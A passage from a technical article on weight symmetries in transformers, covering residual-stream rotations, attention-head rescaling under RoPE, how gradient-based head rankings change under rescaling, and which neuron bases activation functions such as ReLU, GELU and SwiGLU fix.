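The result is an RMSNorm network with the same outputs, and any orthogonal map can act on its stream. Strictly, this changes the architecture. If the network must keep its LayerNorms, we can still fold the gains, but M must map the vector (1, 1, …, 1) to itself or to its negative. Every rotation is still possible in the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to that vector.

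LayerNorm's mean subtraction also creates a small symmetry that RMSNorm lacks. In a pre-norm model where everything reads the stream through LayerNorm, adding any multiple of (1, 1, …, 1) to a neuron's write vector does not change the output. The angle between two write vectors is therefore well defined only after subtracting each vector's mean from it.

### Normalization after a block

In a post-norm transformer, which computes Norm(x + F(x)), the normalized vector goes both to the next block and to the next skip connection. Without gains, rotations are still allowed, and Ashkboos and colleagues give their proof for this arrangement. Gains cause a problem because folding them into the next read matrices would leave the skip connection with a vector that lacks the gain, and the skip connection has no matrix to fold it into. After a 45-degree rotation, the example above would need the matrix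 with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) on a path that can only scale each coordinate separately.

One might try to escape by using one rotation before the normalization and another after it. Let M be the map before the normalization and N the map after it. The new gains must then form the diagonal matrix D = Mᵀdiag(γ)N. The next normalization limits N to an orthogonal map times a scale c, so NNᵀ is c² times the identity. Multiplying D by its own transpose gives

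D² = c² Mᵀdiag(γ)²M

and this is diagonal only if M doesn't mix coordinates whose gains differ in magnitude. If all magnitudes differ, M has to be a signed permutation.

A similar problem arises in designs that normalize a block's output just before adding it to the stream, as in x + Norm(F(x)). The gain is then the last operation before the addition. We can't fold it into W₂, because the normalization lies between them, or into the next read matrix, because that matrix also receives the skip connection's contribution, which has no such gain. If the stream also passes through a normalization before the unembedding, M can only be a rotation with a scale, and the same calculation then limits it to signed permutations.

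A gain placed after a block, unlike one placed before it, gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because folding cannot remove it. The basis is the same in every layer, because all layers share the stream's coordinates and their gains act along the same axes.

### Tests on trained models

These symmetries follow from algebra, so an experiment can only check that someone has applied them correctly and show how much an error matters. Sweeney randomly relabelled the coordinates of seven models and compared their output scores before and after on a handful of short prompts, or on random images for the vision model. Sweeney applied signed permutations to the five models that use RMSNorm or an equivalent (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B-chat, TinyLlama-1.1B and T5-small) and plain permutations to the two that use LayerNorm (BERT-base and the vision model ViT-B/16). No score changed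 by more than 1.28 × 10⁻⁴, which is consistent with rounding.

For comparison, flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed a score by 105.8. The theorem forbids this map. In a second control, Sweeney added biases to the first layer of TinyLlama and then applied a permitted map to everything except those biases. This changed a score by 10.1. Neither control tests the forbidden case in the table above, a rotation that mixes coordinates while distinct gains stay in place.

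A further experiment shows what happens to something trained in one coordinate system and used in another. Sweeney trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of low-rank additions to the weights, that teaches Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of sentences. The adapter reached an accuracy of 0.945 on 872 examples. Sweeney then relabelled the base model with a random signed permutation and attached the adapter in several ways:

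| How the adapter was transferred | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reordered and with signs flipped | 0.944 |
| Unchanged | 0.622 |
| Reordered, signs ignored | 0.523 |
| No adapter | 0.525 |

The gap between 0.945 and 0.944 is one example. Ignoring the signs made the adapter useless even though every coordinate was in the right place. About half the signs in a random signed permutation are negative, so the correct and reversed contributions cancel on average. In a smaller test on TinyLlama, with 200 examples, the complete transfer again preserved the full accuracy of 0.950. Ignoring the signs gave 0.795, compared with 0.740 without an adapter.

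Sweeney also relabelled TinyLlama and transferred steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. The vectors' effect on the output stayed the same to within 3 × 10⁻⁵, but almost none of their ten largest coordinates were the same before and after relabelling.

Models trained independently compute different functions, so no theorem implies that they differ by such a relabelling. Sweeney fitted maps from the stream of Qwen2-1.5B to that of Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested them on new text. The best signed permutation predicted the second model's values worse than their average did, with an R² of −0.72 (1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than the average). An orthogonal map reached 0.15 and a general linear map 0.47. So the symmetries of the stream account for only a small part of the difference between these two models. Fine-tuning, by contrast, mostly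 preserves the coordinates. When Sweeney compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with its mathematics version, 96.2% of the coordinates matched the same coordinate in the other model, and in several other pairs of a base model and its descendant all of them did.

### A different rotation for each block

SliceGPT uses the freedom to rotate the residual stream to compress the model. Ashkboos and colleagues originally planned to find a single rotation for the whole network that would concentrate the stream's variation in a few coordinates, and then delete the others. They found that the important directions differed between blocks, so they gave each block its own rotation, which requires an extra matrix on each skip path. This matrix adds computation because it cannot be folded into existing weights, but deleting coordinates makes it smaller too.

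SliceGPT chooses the rotations with principal component analysis (PCA). Sample text is run through the model to collect the normalized stream vectors x at a block, and the matrices xᵀx are added up. The eigenvectors of the sum are the new axes, ordered by how much of the vectors' squared length lies along each. Rotating to these axes leaves the outputs exactly the same, but deleting the last coordinates is an approximation. With 25% slicing, Llama-2 70B kept 96% of its average performance on five question-answering and reasoning tasks, and 99% after brief fine-tuning.

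In one sense these axes are layer-local, since each block of the rewritten network has its own. They also don't depend on the coordinates the model comes in. If someone rotates the original stream, the principal directions rotate with it and keep the same relation to every read and write vector, except where eigenvalues are tied. This would not be true if arbitrary invertible maps were allowed, because stretching the stream along one direction can change which directions have the most variation. Normalization limits M to rotations and a scale, so "the direction of largest variation at layer 12" is a well-defined property of the model on a given set of texts.

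But these axes depend on the sample text and on the statistic that the researcher chooses to preserve, so the model's function alone does not determine them. *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) replaces the PCA criterion with one that also accounts for how much a change in each direction affects the model's predictions. A direction with little variation can still have a large effect on the output, so this method selects different axes for the same model. When 30% of Llama 3.2 3B was pruned, the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the original and the pruned predictions was 0.94, compared with 1.58 for SliceGPT.

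Both methods start from equally valid coordinates for the same network, and the better choice depends on what one wants to delete. The choice doesn't affect the layer in which a computation happens, because before any deletion every neuron and head receives the same numbers in the same layer with either choice.

### A scale that varies with depth

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) argues that some comparisons of sizes at different depths have no meaning, even though rotations leave lengths unchanged. The argument concerns the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding which words an intermediate stream vector makes the model more likely to produce. For each layer ℓ, the lens uses a matrix J_ℓ, the average derivative of the final stream vector with respect to the stream vector at layer ℓ. It applies J_ℓ to the intermediate vector, normalizes the result and multiplies it by the unembedding.

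Mazaheri considers rescaling a network's stream at each layer ℓ by a different positive number a_ℓ, without changing the function the network computes. The normalization layers remove these factors before any block reads the stream. But the rescaling multiplies J_ℓ by a_final/a_ℓ, where a_final is the factor at the last layer. Doubling the stream at layer 12 alone, for example, halves J₁₂. The overall size of J_ℓ can therefore be made to rise or fall with depth in any pattern, and Mazaheri concludes that such sizes can't support a claim about the model. The lens's readout doesn't change, because the normalization after J_ℓ removes the factor. Quantities that ignore scale, such as the angle between two vectors or the rank of a word in the readout, don't change either. Mazaheri therefore takes all measurements after the final normalization.

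The scope of this objection depends on which networks count as equivalent. A separate scale for each block, like a separate rotation, needs an extra factor on each skip path, here a_ℓ₊₁/a_ℓ, so the rescaled network is not an ordinary pre-norm transformer. Among ordinary pre-norm transformers, the changes of basis described above allow only one scale for the whole stream. This scale leaves J_ℓ unchanged, and a rotation leaves the overall size of J_ℓ unchanged, so comparing sizes across layers has a definite meaning for these networks. The comparison describes how that architecture carries out the function, and it would not stay valid if the network were translated into an architecture with scaled skip paths.

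The rescaling is a true weight symmetry in some architectures, including unconstrained hyper-connections, which have one free scale factor per block, and post-norm models. In a post-norm model, we can multiply a normalization layer's gain and offset by a positive number a, divide the next block's read matrices by a, and multiply its write matrices and output bias by a. The sum of the skip path and the block's output is then a times its old value. The next normalization removes this factor, apart from the effect of ε, so each normalization layer can have its own scale. In such models, comparing stream lengths at layers 12 and 24 gives no information about the function, whereas in a pre-norm model with plain skip connections the ratio of those lengths is the same in every basis.

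## Rescaling and mixing inside attention heads

The changes of basis described so far act on the residual stream, so they require adjusting every layer. But an attention head's queries, keys and values are used only inside that head, so we can change their coordinates without adjusting any other head or layer.

### The two products that define a head

Let x and y be the normalized vectors of two tokens. Leaving out the constant √dₕ, head i gives the pair the score

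xQᵢ(yKᵢ)ᵀ = xQᵢKᵢᵀyᵀ

Qᵢ and Kᵢ affect the score only through the product QᵢKᵢᵀ. For any invertible dₕ × dₕ matrix S, we can replace Qᵢ by QᵢS and Kᵢ by Kᵢ(S⁻¹)ᵀ. The product becomes QᵢSS⁻¹Kᵢᵀ = QᵢKᵢᵀ, so the attention pattern stays the same.

The head then adds AᵢNorm(X)VᵢOᵢ to the stream. The attention pattern Aᵢ multiplies from the left and mixes tokens, while Vᵢ and Oᵢ multiply from the right and mix coordinates. Nothing nonlinear lies between Vᵢ and Oᵢ, so the head's output depends on them only through the OV product VᵢOᵢ. We can therefore replace Vᵢ by VᵢT and Oᵢ by T⁻¹Oᵢ for any invertible matrix T without changing the output. The layer sums the outputs of its heads, so we can also list the heads in any order.

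The simplest case is a head with dₕ = 1, whose queries, keys and values are single numbers. Suppose the current token has query 1 and can attend to two tokens with keys 2 and 1. The scores are 2 and 1, and softmax turns them into attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If we double the query matrix and halve the key matrix, the query becomes 2 and the keys become 1 and 0.5, so the scores are still 2 and 1. Doubling the query matrix alone would give scores of 4 and 2 and attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the two tokens have values 3 and 1 and the output weight is 1, the head outputs 0.73 × 3 + 0.27 × 1 = 2.46. Doubling the values and halving the output weight leaves this number unchanged.

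Any query, key and value biases change along with their matrices. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, points out that some biases, including the key bias, have no effect on an attention layer. The key bias adds the same number to all of the current token's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output.

### Why a factor cannot leave its head

A factor can move from Vᵢ to Oᵢ because only Oᵢ reads the head's values. It can't move from Oᵢ to a read matrix in a later layer, because that matrix also reads everything else in the residual stream.

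Suppose the stream already contains 5 along some direction and the head adds 2. Leaving normalization aside, a neuron in the next layer that reads this direction with weight 1 receives 7. If we double the head's output and halve the neuron's weight, the neuron receives (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5. To get 7 again, we would also have to double the 5 and everything else written in this direction, which would be a change of basis for the whole stream. For the same reason, we can't move a factor from Vᵢ back into the write matrices of earlier layers. S and T therefore change only the weights inside one head.

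### Why softmax prevents heads from mixing

One might expect more freedom than this, because the layer adds its heads together. Perhaps one head could take over part of another's work.

If attention heads used their raw scores as weights, without softmax, two heads could be mixed without changing their combined output. Heads with QK products C₁ and C₂ and OV products D₁ and D₂ could be replaced by heads with QK products C₁ + C₂ and C₁ − C₂ and OV products ½(D₁ + D₂) and ½(D₁ − D₂), respectively, as long as the heads are wide enough to hold these products.

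With softmax, heads with different QK products respond differently to the length of the context. Let the context consist of the current token x and n copies of another token y. Head i gives the copies a combined weight of n/(n + rᵢ), where rᵢ is the exponential of x's score with itself minus its score with y. The head therefore writes

xVᵢOᵢ + n/(n + rᵢ) · (y − x)VᵢOᵢ

If two heads have r = 1 and r = 3, their combined weights on the copies of y are 0.5 and 0.25 for one copy, 0.75 and 0.5 for three copies, and 0.9 and 0.75 for nine. The ratio between the two heads falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.2, so no fixed multiple of one head can match the other at every length. In general, a linear combination of the curves n/(n + rᵢ) with different rᵢ is constant only if all the coefficients are zero. Two heads with different QK products have different rᵢ for almost every choice of x and y. If the outputs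 of such heads add up to zero for every input, each (y − x)VᵢOᵢ must therefore be zero, so every OV product is zero.

This argument simplifies a proof by Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, who also use one token followed by copies of another. They conclude that an attention layer has no symmetries beyond S, T and the order of the heads. Their theorem compares two layers with the same number of heads, under these conditions:

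- The head width is no larger than d.
- Every QK product and every OV product has the full rank that the head width allows.
- No two heads in the same layer have the same QK product.

If the two layers give the same output for every input of every length, their heads match one to one, and invertible matrices S and T relate the heads in each pair. This is because the outputs of one layer's heads minus those of the other's sum to zero. Since no OV product is zero, each head must have the same QK product as a head in the other layer, and the OV products of the two must also be equal. Two factorizations of the same full-rank product differ only by an invertible matrix, which gives S and T.

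The conditions hold for generic weights. If two heads had the same QK product, they would have the same attention pattern, and only the sum of their OV products would matter. We could move part of one head's OV product to the other. If a product had less than full rank, part of the head would be unused, and the weights in that part could change without affecting the output.

Tran and colleagues allow any input vectors, whereas a head in a pre-norm transformer receives only normalized ones. The argument with copies still works for the outputs of RMSNorm, since differences between vectors of equal length point in every direction. LayerNorm adds a small freedom. Once its gain has moved into the read matrices, its outputs are always perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), so changing how a read matrix acts on that direction has no effect. The theorem covers only one layer at a time, so it leaves open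 whether a head could move to another layer.

S and T together have 2dₕ² entries, and a head's four matrices have 4ddₕ, so in a layer with H heads of width d/H, a share 1/(2H) of each head's weights is redundant. Morrow stresses that this share falls from one half for a single head to a small fraction for many heads. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 heads of width 64 per layer, 8,192 of a head's 196,608 weights are redundant, or about 4%.

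### Rotary position encoding

Attention as described so far does not depend on token order, except through the mask. Older models add a position vector to each token's embedding. This changes the input to the attention layer but not the layer itself, so S and T can be chosen as freely as before.

Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. RoPE divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The rotations affect the score between two tokens only through the distance Δ between them, so the score becomes xQᵢR_ΔKᵢᵀyᵀ, where R_Δ contains the rotations for that distance.

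A matrix S would now produce QᵢSR_ΔS⁻¹Kᵢᵀ. For S to cancel at every distance, it must commute with every R_Δ. S can commute with them if it rotates or uniformly scales a single plane, but not if it mixes planes with different speeds or stretches a plane in only one direction. S can therefore contain only one rotation and one scale per plane.

The table shows this for a head with one plane, query (1, 2) and key (2, 1). In the third column, S turns the plane by 90 degrees and doubles the query. In the fourth, S is the matrix M from the earlier examples, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

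| | Original | Rotation and scale | Mixing by M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 2) | (4, −2) | (1, 3) |
| Key | (2, 1) | (0.5, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Score without RoPE | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Score when RoPE turns the plane by 90 degrees | 3 | 3 | 2 |

For a head of width 64, RoPE reduces the free entries of S from 4,096 to 64, two for each of the 32 planes. T keeps all 4,096, because RoPE doesn't rotate the values. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that the only other symmetry of a RoPE attention layer is reordering its heads. Their theorem requires the query, key, value and output matrices of every head to have rank dₕ. Each QᵢR_ΔKᵢᵀ must also be nonzero, and no two heads in a layer may have the same scores at every distance. They prove, rather than assume, that two layers computing the same function have the same number of heads.

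The paper concludes from RoPE's smaller symmetry group that RoPE attention can represent a strictly larger class of functions, and offers this as a reason for RoPE's popularity. The smaller group supports only the weaker claim that the same number of weights describes a higher-dimensional family of functions. That family needn't contain every function that ordinary attention can represent. For example, if RoPE rotates every plane, a head can't have nonzero scores that are the same at all distances, whereas an ordinary head's scores never depend on distance.

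*Functional Equivalence in Attention* also measures how much these symmetries account for the differences between separately trained heads. The researchers reinitialized the first attention layer of six-layer image and text classifiers and retrained only that layer, several times. They measured the loss barrier between pairs of retrained layers, which is the largest rise in loss along a straight line from one set of weights to the other. Reordering the heads to match left 62% to 91% of the original barrier, depending on the dataset and position encoding. Matching the coordinates inside the heads as well left only 7% to 12%, so much of the apparent difference between two trained layers in this setting came from their coordinates. When the researchers retrained whole models on large datasets such as ImageNet and WikiText-103, barriers remained after matching. They can't tell whether a better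 matching would have removed those barriers.

### Shared keys and normalized queries

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. A change to either shared matrix affects the whole group, so all the group's query matrices need the same S, and all its output matrices need the same T⁻¹. A layer with 32 query heads in 8 groups then has 8 free choices of S and 8 of T, instead of 32 of each. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) gives this rule for scale factors, and *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) gives it for rotations of the values. We can still reorder the groups, and the query heads inside a group, but we can't move a query head to a group with different keys or values.

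Query-key normalization, another common design, applies a normalization layer to a head's queries and keys before comparing them. With RMSNorm and without RoPE, the score is

Norm(xQᵢ) diag(γ_q) diag(γ_k) Norm(yKᵢ)ᵀ

where γ_q and γ_k are the gains for queries and keys. Doubling Qᵢ now has no effect on its own, because the normalization removes the factor. Kim notes the same property for weights that feed into a batch-normalized unit. A factor can no longer pass between Qᵢ and Kᵢ, only between their gains. We can double any entry of γ_q and halve the corresponding entry of γ_k.

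The normalization also limits mixing. S must be orthogonal up to a scale factor to pass through RMSNorm. If the products of corresponding gains all differ in magnitude, S must also be a signed permutation, by the same calculation as for gains after a block. RoPE restricts S further. If the two query gains of a plane differ in magnitude, S can act on that plane only by quarter turns and sign flips.

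### Which structure belongs to a single layer

The columns of Qᵢ span the subspace of the residual stream from which the head computes its queries. Multiplying Qᵢ by S changes the columns but not the subspace they span. The same is true of the columns of Kᵢ and Vᵢ, and of the rows of Oᵢ, which span the subspace the head writes to. Under the conditions of the 2024 theorem, the function of an attention layer therefore determines how many heads it has and which subspaces each head reads from and writes to. This structure is specific to each layer, since the heads in layer 12 can have different subspaces from those in layer 13.

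But the function doesn't determine any axes inside these subspaces. In a standard head, query coordinate 7 has no meaning of its own, because S can replace it with almost any combination of the 64 coordinates. RoPE fixes the planes, so a researcher can say that a head relies on its seventh plane, which turns at a known speed, but the two axes inside that plane are still arbitrary.

We can still choose axes by some criterion, as SliceGPT does for the stream. For example, the singular value decomposition of an OV product gives one set of directions for reading and another for writing, ordered by how strongly the head transmits them. These directions don't depend on T. If the preceding gains have been folded into Vᵢ, the directions also rotate with the stream under the remaining changes of basis, except where singular values are equal.

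Coordinates inside a head matter once an elementwise operation acts on them. Quantization is one such operation. It stores numbers with fewer bits, rounding each one separately. Bento and Seabra learned rotations that spread large activations over many coordinates. They merged the rotation T of each head's values into Vᵢ and Oᵢ, so it required no extra computation when running the model. They did not rotate the queries and keys because RoPE allows too few rotations there.

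At normal precision, LLaMA-2 7B with these rotations had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 4.08, the same as a control model fine-tuned without them. With weights rounded to 4 bits, the perplexity was 5.45 with the rotations and 13.22 without them. These figures come from a single stretch of 2,048 tokens. The rotated model also had rotations inside its MLPs, which need an extra operation at runtime, so the figures do not show how much the value rotations contributed.

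Training may also make some of the equivalent weights more likely than others. Many training methods use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Bento and Seabra point out that rotations leave this penalty unchanged, but invertible matrices in general do not. If we multiply Qᵢ by c and divide Kᵢ by c, the penalty is smallest when c makes their norms equal. Kim found that eight public models were already close to this balance and needed scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077 to reach it. This is consistent with an effect of weight decay but doesn't show that weight decay caused the balance.

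### How rescaling changes gradient-based rankings

Researchers often judge a head's importance by the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the head's weights. This size depends on the scale of the weights. If we double Qᵢ and halve Kᵢ, the gradient for Qᵢ halves and the gradient for Kᵢ doubles.

Suppose both gradients of a head have norm 1, which gives a combined norm of 1.41. After the rescaling, they have norms 0.5 and 2, and the combined norm is 2.06. A second head whose two gradients both have norm 1.2 has a combined norm of 1.70, so it ranks above the first head before the rescaling and below it afterwards, although neither head's computation has changed. Kim proves that independent rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as none of the gradients is zero, because a suitable factor can make any head's combined norm as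 large as we like. The result also applies to value and output matrices, and to neurons in gated MLPs.

Kim rescaled the heads of trained models, checked that the outputs had not changed, and compared the gradient rankings before and after. In 66 tests on single layers of text classifiers, no predicted label changed, but in the median test only one of the three highest-ranked heads stayed in the top three. In 324 tests on a DistilBERT model, the average overlap of the top three fell from 0.787 after mild rescaling to 0.512 after strong rescaling.

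Kim also rescaled the heads in every layer and then removed the 15% of heads with the smallest gradients. The largest effect in 14 such tests was in an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The two equivalent versions lost 22 heads each, 18 of which were the same. One version then had an accuracy of 50.92%, close to guessing, and the other had 94.84%.

Other measures gave the same top three heads in all 66 tests. One is the change in the output when a head is removed. Another is the norm of each weight matrix times the norm of its gradient, a product in which the scale factors cancel. A third uses gradients computed after rescaling each pair of matrices to equal norms. Agreement doesn't make a measure accurate, and Kim notes that pruning after such rescaling can still harm the model.

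If the heads in layer 12 have larger gradients than those in layer 5, the difference may reflect the scale of the weights rather than how much each layer matters. Removing heads and measuring the change in the model's output avoids this problem because it directly tests the function the model computes.

### Measures built from the products

Another way to avoid the problem is to compute measures from the QK and OV products themselves. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, does this for heads with RoPE. The measure, ρ, compares the part of the QK product that changes with distance to the product without any rotation:

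ρ = average over Δ of ‖Qᵢ(R_Δ − I)Kᵢᵀ‖² / ‖QᵢKᵢᵀ‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and the distances Δ are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length. If a head has a single plane, and Qᵢ and Kᵢ each have perpendicular columns of equal length, the ratio is 4 sin²(θ/2), where θ is the angle by which RoPE turns the plane. The ratio is close to 0 when the plane barely turns and reaches 4 at half a turn. A low ρ therefore means that distance has little effect on a head's scores. The rotations and scales that RoPE allows don't change ρ.

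Bento compared ρ with how strongly heads behave as induction heads. When a text contains A followed by B and then A again, these heads look back to the earlier occurrence and predict B. Bento measured this behaviour on repeated random sequences. In all four models, stronger induction heads tended to have lower ρ:

| Model | Rank correlation with ρ | Position of the ten strongest induction heads |
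|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

This makes sense because an induction head attends by matching content, wherever it occurs. But many heads with low ρ are not induction heads, so ρ narrows down the candidates without determining which of them are induction heads.

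Bento also used ρ to choose which heads to change with YaRN, a method that alters the RoPE rotations so that a model can handle longer texts. Applying YaRN to all heads of Mistral-7B raised its perplexity on short texts from 7.63 to 19.37. Applying it only to the half with the highest ρ raised perplexity to 12.92. Bento did not report a test with a random half, so the increase may be smaller only because fewer heads changed.

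ρ is invariant only under changes inside the head. Folding the gains of the preceding normalization layer into Qᵢ and Kᵢ turns the QK product into diag(γ)QᵢKᵢᵀdiag(γ), which can change ρ. Comparing ρ between layers therefore requires a convention, such as always folding the gains first. With folded gains, rotating the stream leaves ρ unchanged too.

Bento mentions as a further limitation that adding the same number to all of a token's scores can change ρ without changing the attention pattern. A head without biases can do this exactly only if all normalized token vectors have the same component along some direction. The architecture of models with RMSNorm doesn't guarantee this, but a large component shared by most tokens would have nearly the same effect.

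## MLP neurons: the basis that an elementwise nonlinearity fixes

The coordinates inside an attention head are arbitrary because only linear maps act on them. In an MLP block, an activation function φ between W₁ and W₂ acts on each neuron's input separately. This removes most of the freedom to change coordinates, and how much remains depends on φ.

### Which maps pass through an activation function

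Multiplying W₁ and b₁ on the right by an invertible matrix M changes the neurons' inputs from z to zM. If some invertible matrix M̃ satisfies the earlier condition φ(zM) = φ(z)M̃ for every z, then replacing W₂ with M̃⁻¹W₂ undoes the effect of this change on the MLP's output. Godfrey and colleagues call the set of all M for which such an M̃ exists the intertwiner group of φ. It is a group because it contains the product of any two of its matrices and the inverse of each.

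Godfrey and colleagues prove that if the graph of φ is not a straight line, and φ is differentiable except at finitely many points, then M can only reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a nonzero number. Their proof starts from coordinate j of the condition:

φ(Σₖ zₖMₖⱼ) = Σₖ φ(zₖ)M̃ₖⱼ

Differentiating with respect to zᵢ gives

φ′(Σₖ zₖMₖⱼ) Mᵢⱼ = φ′(zᵢ) M̃ᵢⱼ

The right side depends only on zᵢ. If column j of M had a second nonzero entry, in row l, varying zₗ would change the left side, because φ′ is not constant, but not the right side. So each column of M has only one nonzero entry, and these entries lie in different rows because M is invertible. The function φ determines which values these entries can take.

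### Two ReLU neurons

For ReLU, we can prove the result without derivatives. Let M have rows (a, b) and (c, e), and let p and q be the entries in the first column of M̃. The first coordinate of the condition is

ReLU(az₁ + cz₂) = p ReLU(z₁) + q ReLU(z₂)

1. For z = (1, 0), this gives ReLU(a) = p. For z = (−1, 0), it gives ReLU(−a) = 0, so a can't be negative and p = a. In the same way, c can't be negative and q = c.
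2. For z = (1, −1), the condition becomes ReLU(a − c) = a. If a is positive, c must be zero.
3. At most one of a and c is therefore nonzero, and the same argument applies to b and e.

Since M is invertible, either a and e are positive and b and c are zero, or b and c are positive and a and e are zero. The first kind of matrix rescales the neurons, and the second also swaps them. Both commute with ReLU because ReLU(sz) = s ReLU(z) for every positive s.

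A rotation by 45 degrees, with rows (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), fails:

| Neuron inputs z | ReLU(z) | Rotated inputs zM | ReLU(zM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0) |

A linear map from the second column to the fourth would have to send (1, 1) to the sum of the first two results, (0.71, 1.41), but the correct value is (0, 1.41). The last row is a simpler counterexample because both original neurons output zero, which every linear map sends to zero, but one of the rotated neurons outputs 0.71.

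Godfrey and colleagues tested whether further training could repair such a rotation. They transformed the weights that feed one ReLU layer of a small image classifier, froze the network up to that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The classifier lost significantly less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. This fits the theory, because the next weight matrix can undo a reordering and rescaling exactly, but no matrix can undo a random rotation for all inputs.

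The ReLU group also determines the neuron axes. If the group maps a finite set of directions to itself, each of those directions must lie along an axis. A direction such as (1, 1) cannot belong to such a set, because rescaling the first coordinate turns it into (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on.

### Other activation functions

GELU allows only reordering of the neurons. It computes zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose GELU(sz) = k GELU(z) for every z. Dividing by sz gives Φ(sz) = (k/s)Φ(z). Since Φ is positive and increasing, s must be positive. As z grows, both Φ(sz) and Φ(z) approach 1, so k = s. Then Φ(sz) = Φ(z) for every z, which requires s = 1. The same argument works for SiLU, which replaces Φ with another S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.

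For example, doubling the input multiplies GELU's output by 2.32 at z = 1 and by 0.29 at z = −1, so no single rescaling of the write vector can compensate for both. For normally distributed z, however, Godfrey and colleagues found that GELU(sz) differs from s GELU(z) by a root-mean-square error of about 0.127s for large s, roughly 18% of the output's root mean square. This error is mild, so in practice GELU fixes a neuron's scale only loosely, although in theory it fixes it exactly.

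For tanh, we can reorder the neurons and flip their signs, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), as Zhao and colleagues note. We can't rescale them by any other factor, because tanh levels off at 1 and −1.

The intertwiner group can miss symmetries that involve the output bias. Godfrey and colleagues list only reorderings for the sigmoid function, but because sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), we can also flip the signs of a neuron's read vector, bias and write vector w, and add w to b₂, without changing the block's output. This doesn't work for ReLU or GELU. Even if we flip only the read vector and bias, a ReLU neuron's contribution changes from ReLU(z)w to ReLU(−z)w. The difference, zw, is linear in the block's input, so the constant b₂ cannot cancel it. The differences from several flipped neurons could cancel one another, but for generic weights they don't.

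SwiGLU, the gated design in many current models, computes

(SiLU(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up) W_down

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron has two read vectors, one in the gate matrix and one in the up matrix, and a write vector in the down matrix. Li and Shen point out that we can multiply each neuron's up vector by any nonzero number and divide its write vector by the same number, while leaving the gate alone. If the gate receives 1, the up value is 2 and the write weight is 3, the neuron contributes 0.73 × 2 × 3 = 4.39. An up value of −4 and a write weight of −1.5 give the same result. Rescaling the gate fails for the same reason as for GELU. We also can't mix the up values of two neurons, because this would multiply one neuron's gate by the other neuron's up value, and the original layer contains no such product.

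Since the shared factor can be negative, the sign of a SwiGLU neuron's activation has no meaning without its write vector. An activation of −3 with write vector w adds the same −3w to the stream as an activation of 3 with write vector −w.

Without the SiLU function, a gated layer becomes a bilinear layer, in which each neuron multiplies two linear functions of x. We can then make two changes without affecting the layer's output: swap a neuron's two read vectors, or rescale them and undo the scales in its write vector. The table summarizes the changes available inside a layer.

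| Activation | Changes that leave the layer's output the same |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible mixing of the coordinates |
| ReLU | Reordering; a positive scale for each neuron |
| GELU, SiLU | Reordering |
| tanh | Reordering; a sign flip for each neuron |
| SwiGLU | Reordering; a nonzero scale shared between each neuron's up and down weights |
| Bilinear | Reordering; nonzero scales on both read vectors, undone in the write vector; swapping the two read vectors |

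A layer has preferred neuron axes because its activation function acts on each coordinate separately. Nonlinearity alone would not fix any axes. Zhao and colleagues describe radial activation functions, which multiply a vector by a number that depends only on its length. Rotating a vector before applying such a function gives the same result as rotating it afterward. RMSNorm without gains has this form, which is why it allows rotations of the residual stream.

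### Bilinear layers without their neurons

A bilinear layer still multiplies numbers neuron by neuron, but we can describe its function exactly without referring to neurons. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using this property to make MLPs easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, developed this proposal into a method and tested it on trained models. They also report that bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU in language modelling.

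The method starts with a direction u in the layer's output. The output along u is a weighted sum of products of two linear functions of x, so it equals xQxᵀ for some matrix Q, which Pearce and colleagues call an interaction matrix. We can replace Q by the average of Q and its transpose, because the rest contributes nothing when x appears on both sides. The resulting symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length 1, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and the output is

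xQxᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢ(xvᵢ)²

Suppose a single neuron outputs the product x₁x₂. Its interaction matrix has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), with eigenvalues ½ and −½ and eigenvectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The formula then becomes

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

For x = (3, 1), both sides equal 3. One neuron with two read vectors computes the same function as two neurons that square their inputs, so we can't tell the two descriptions apart from the output.

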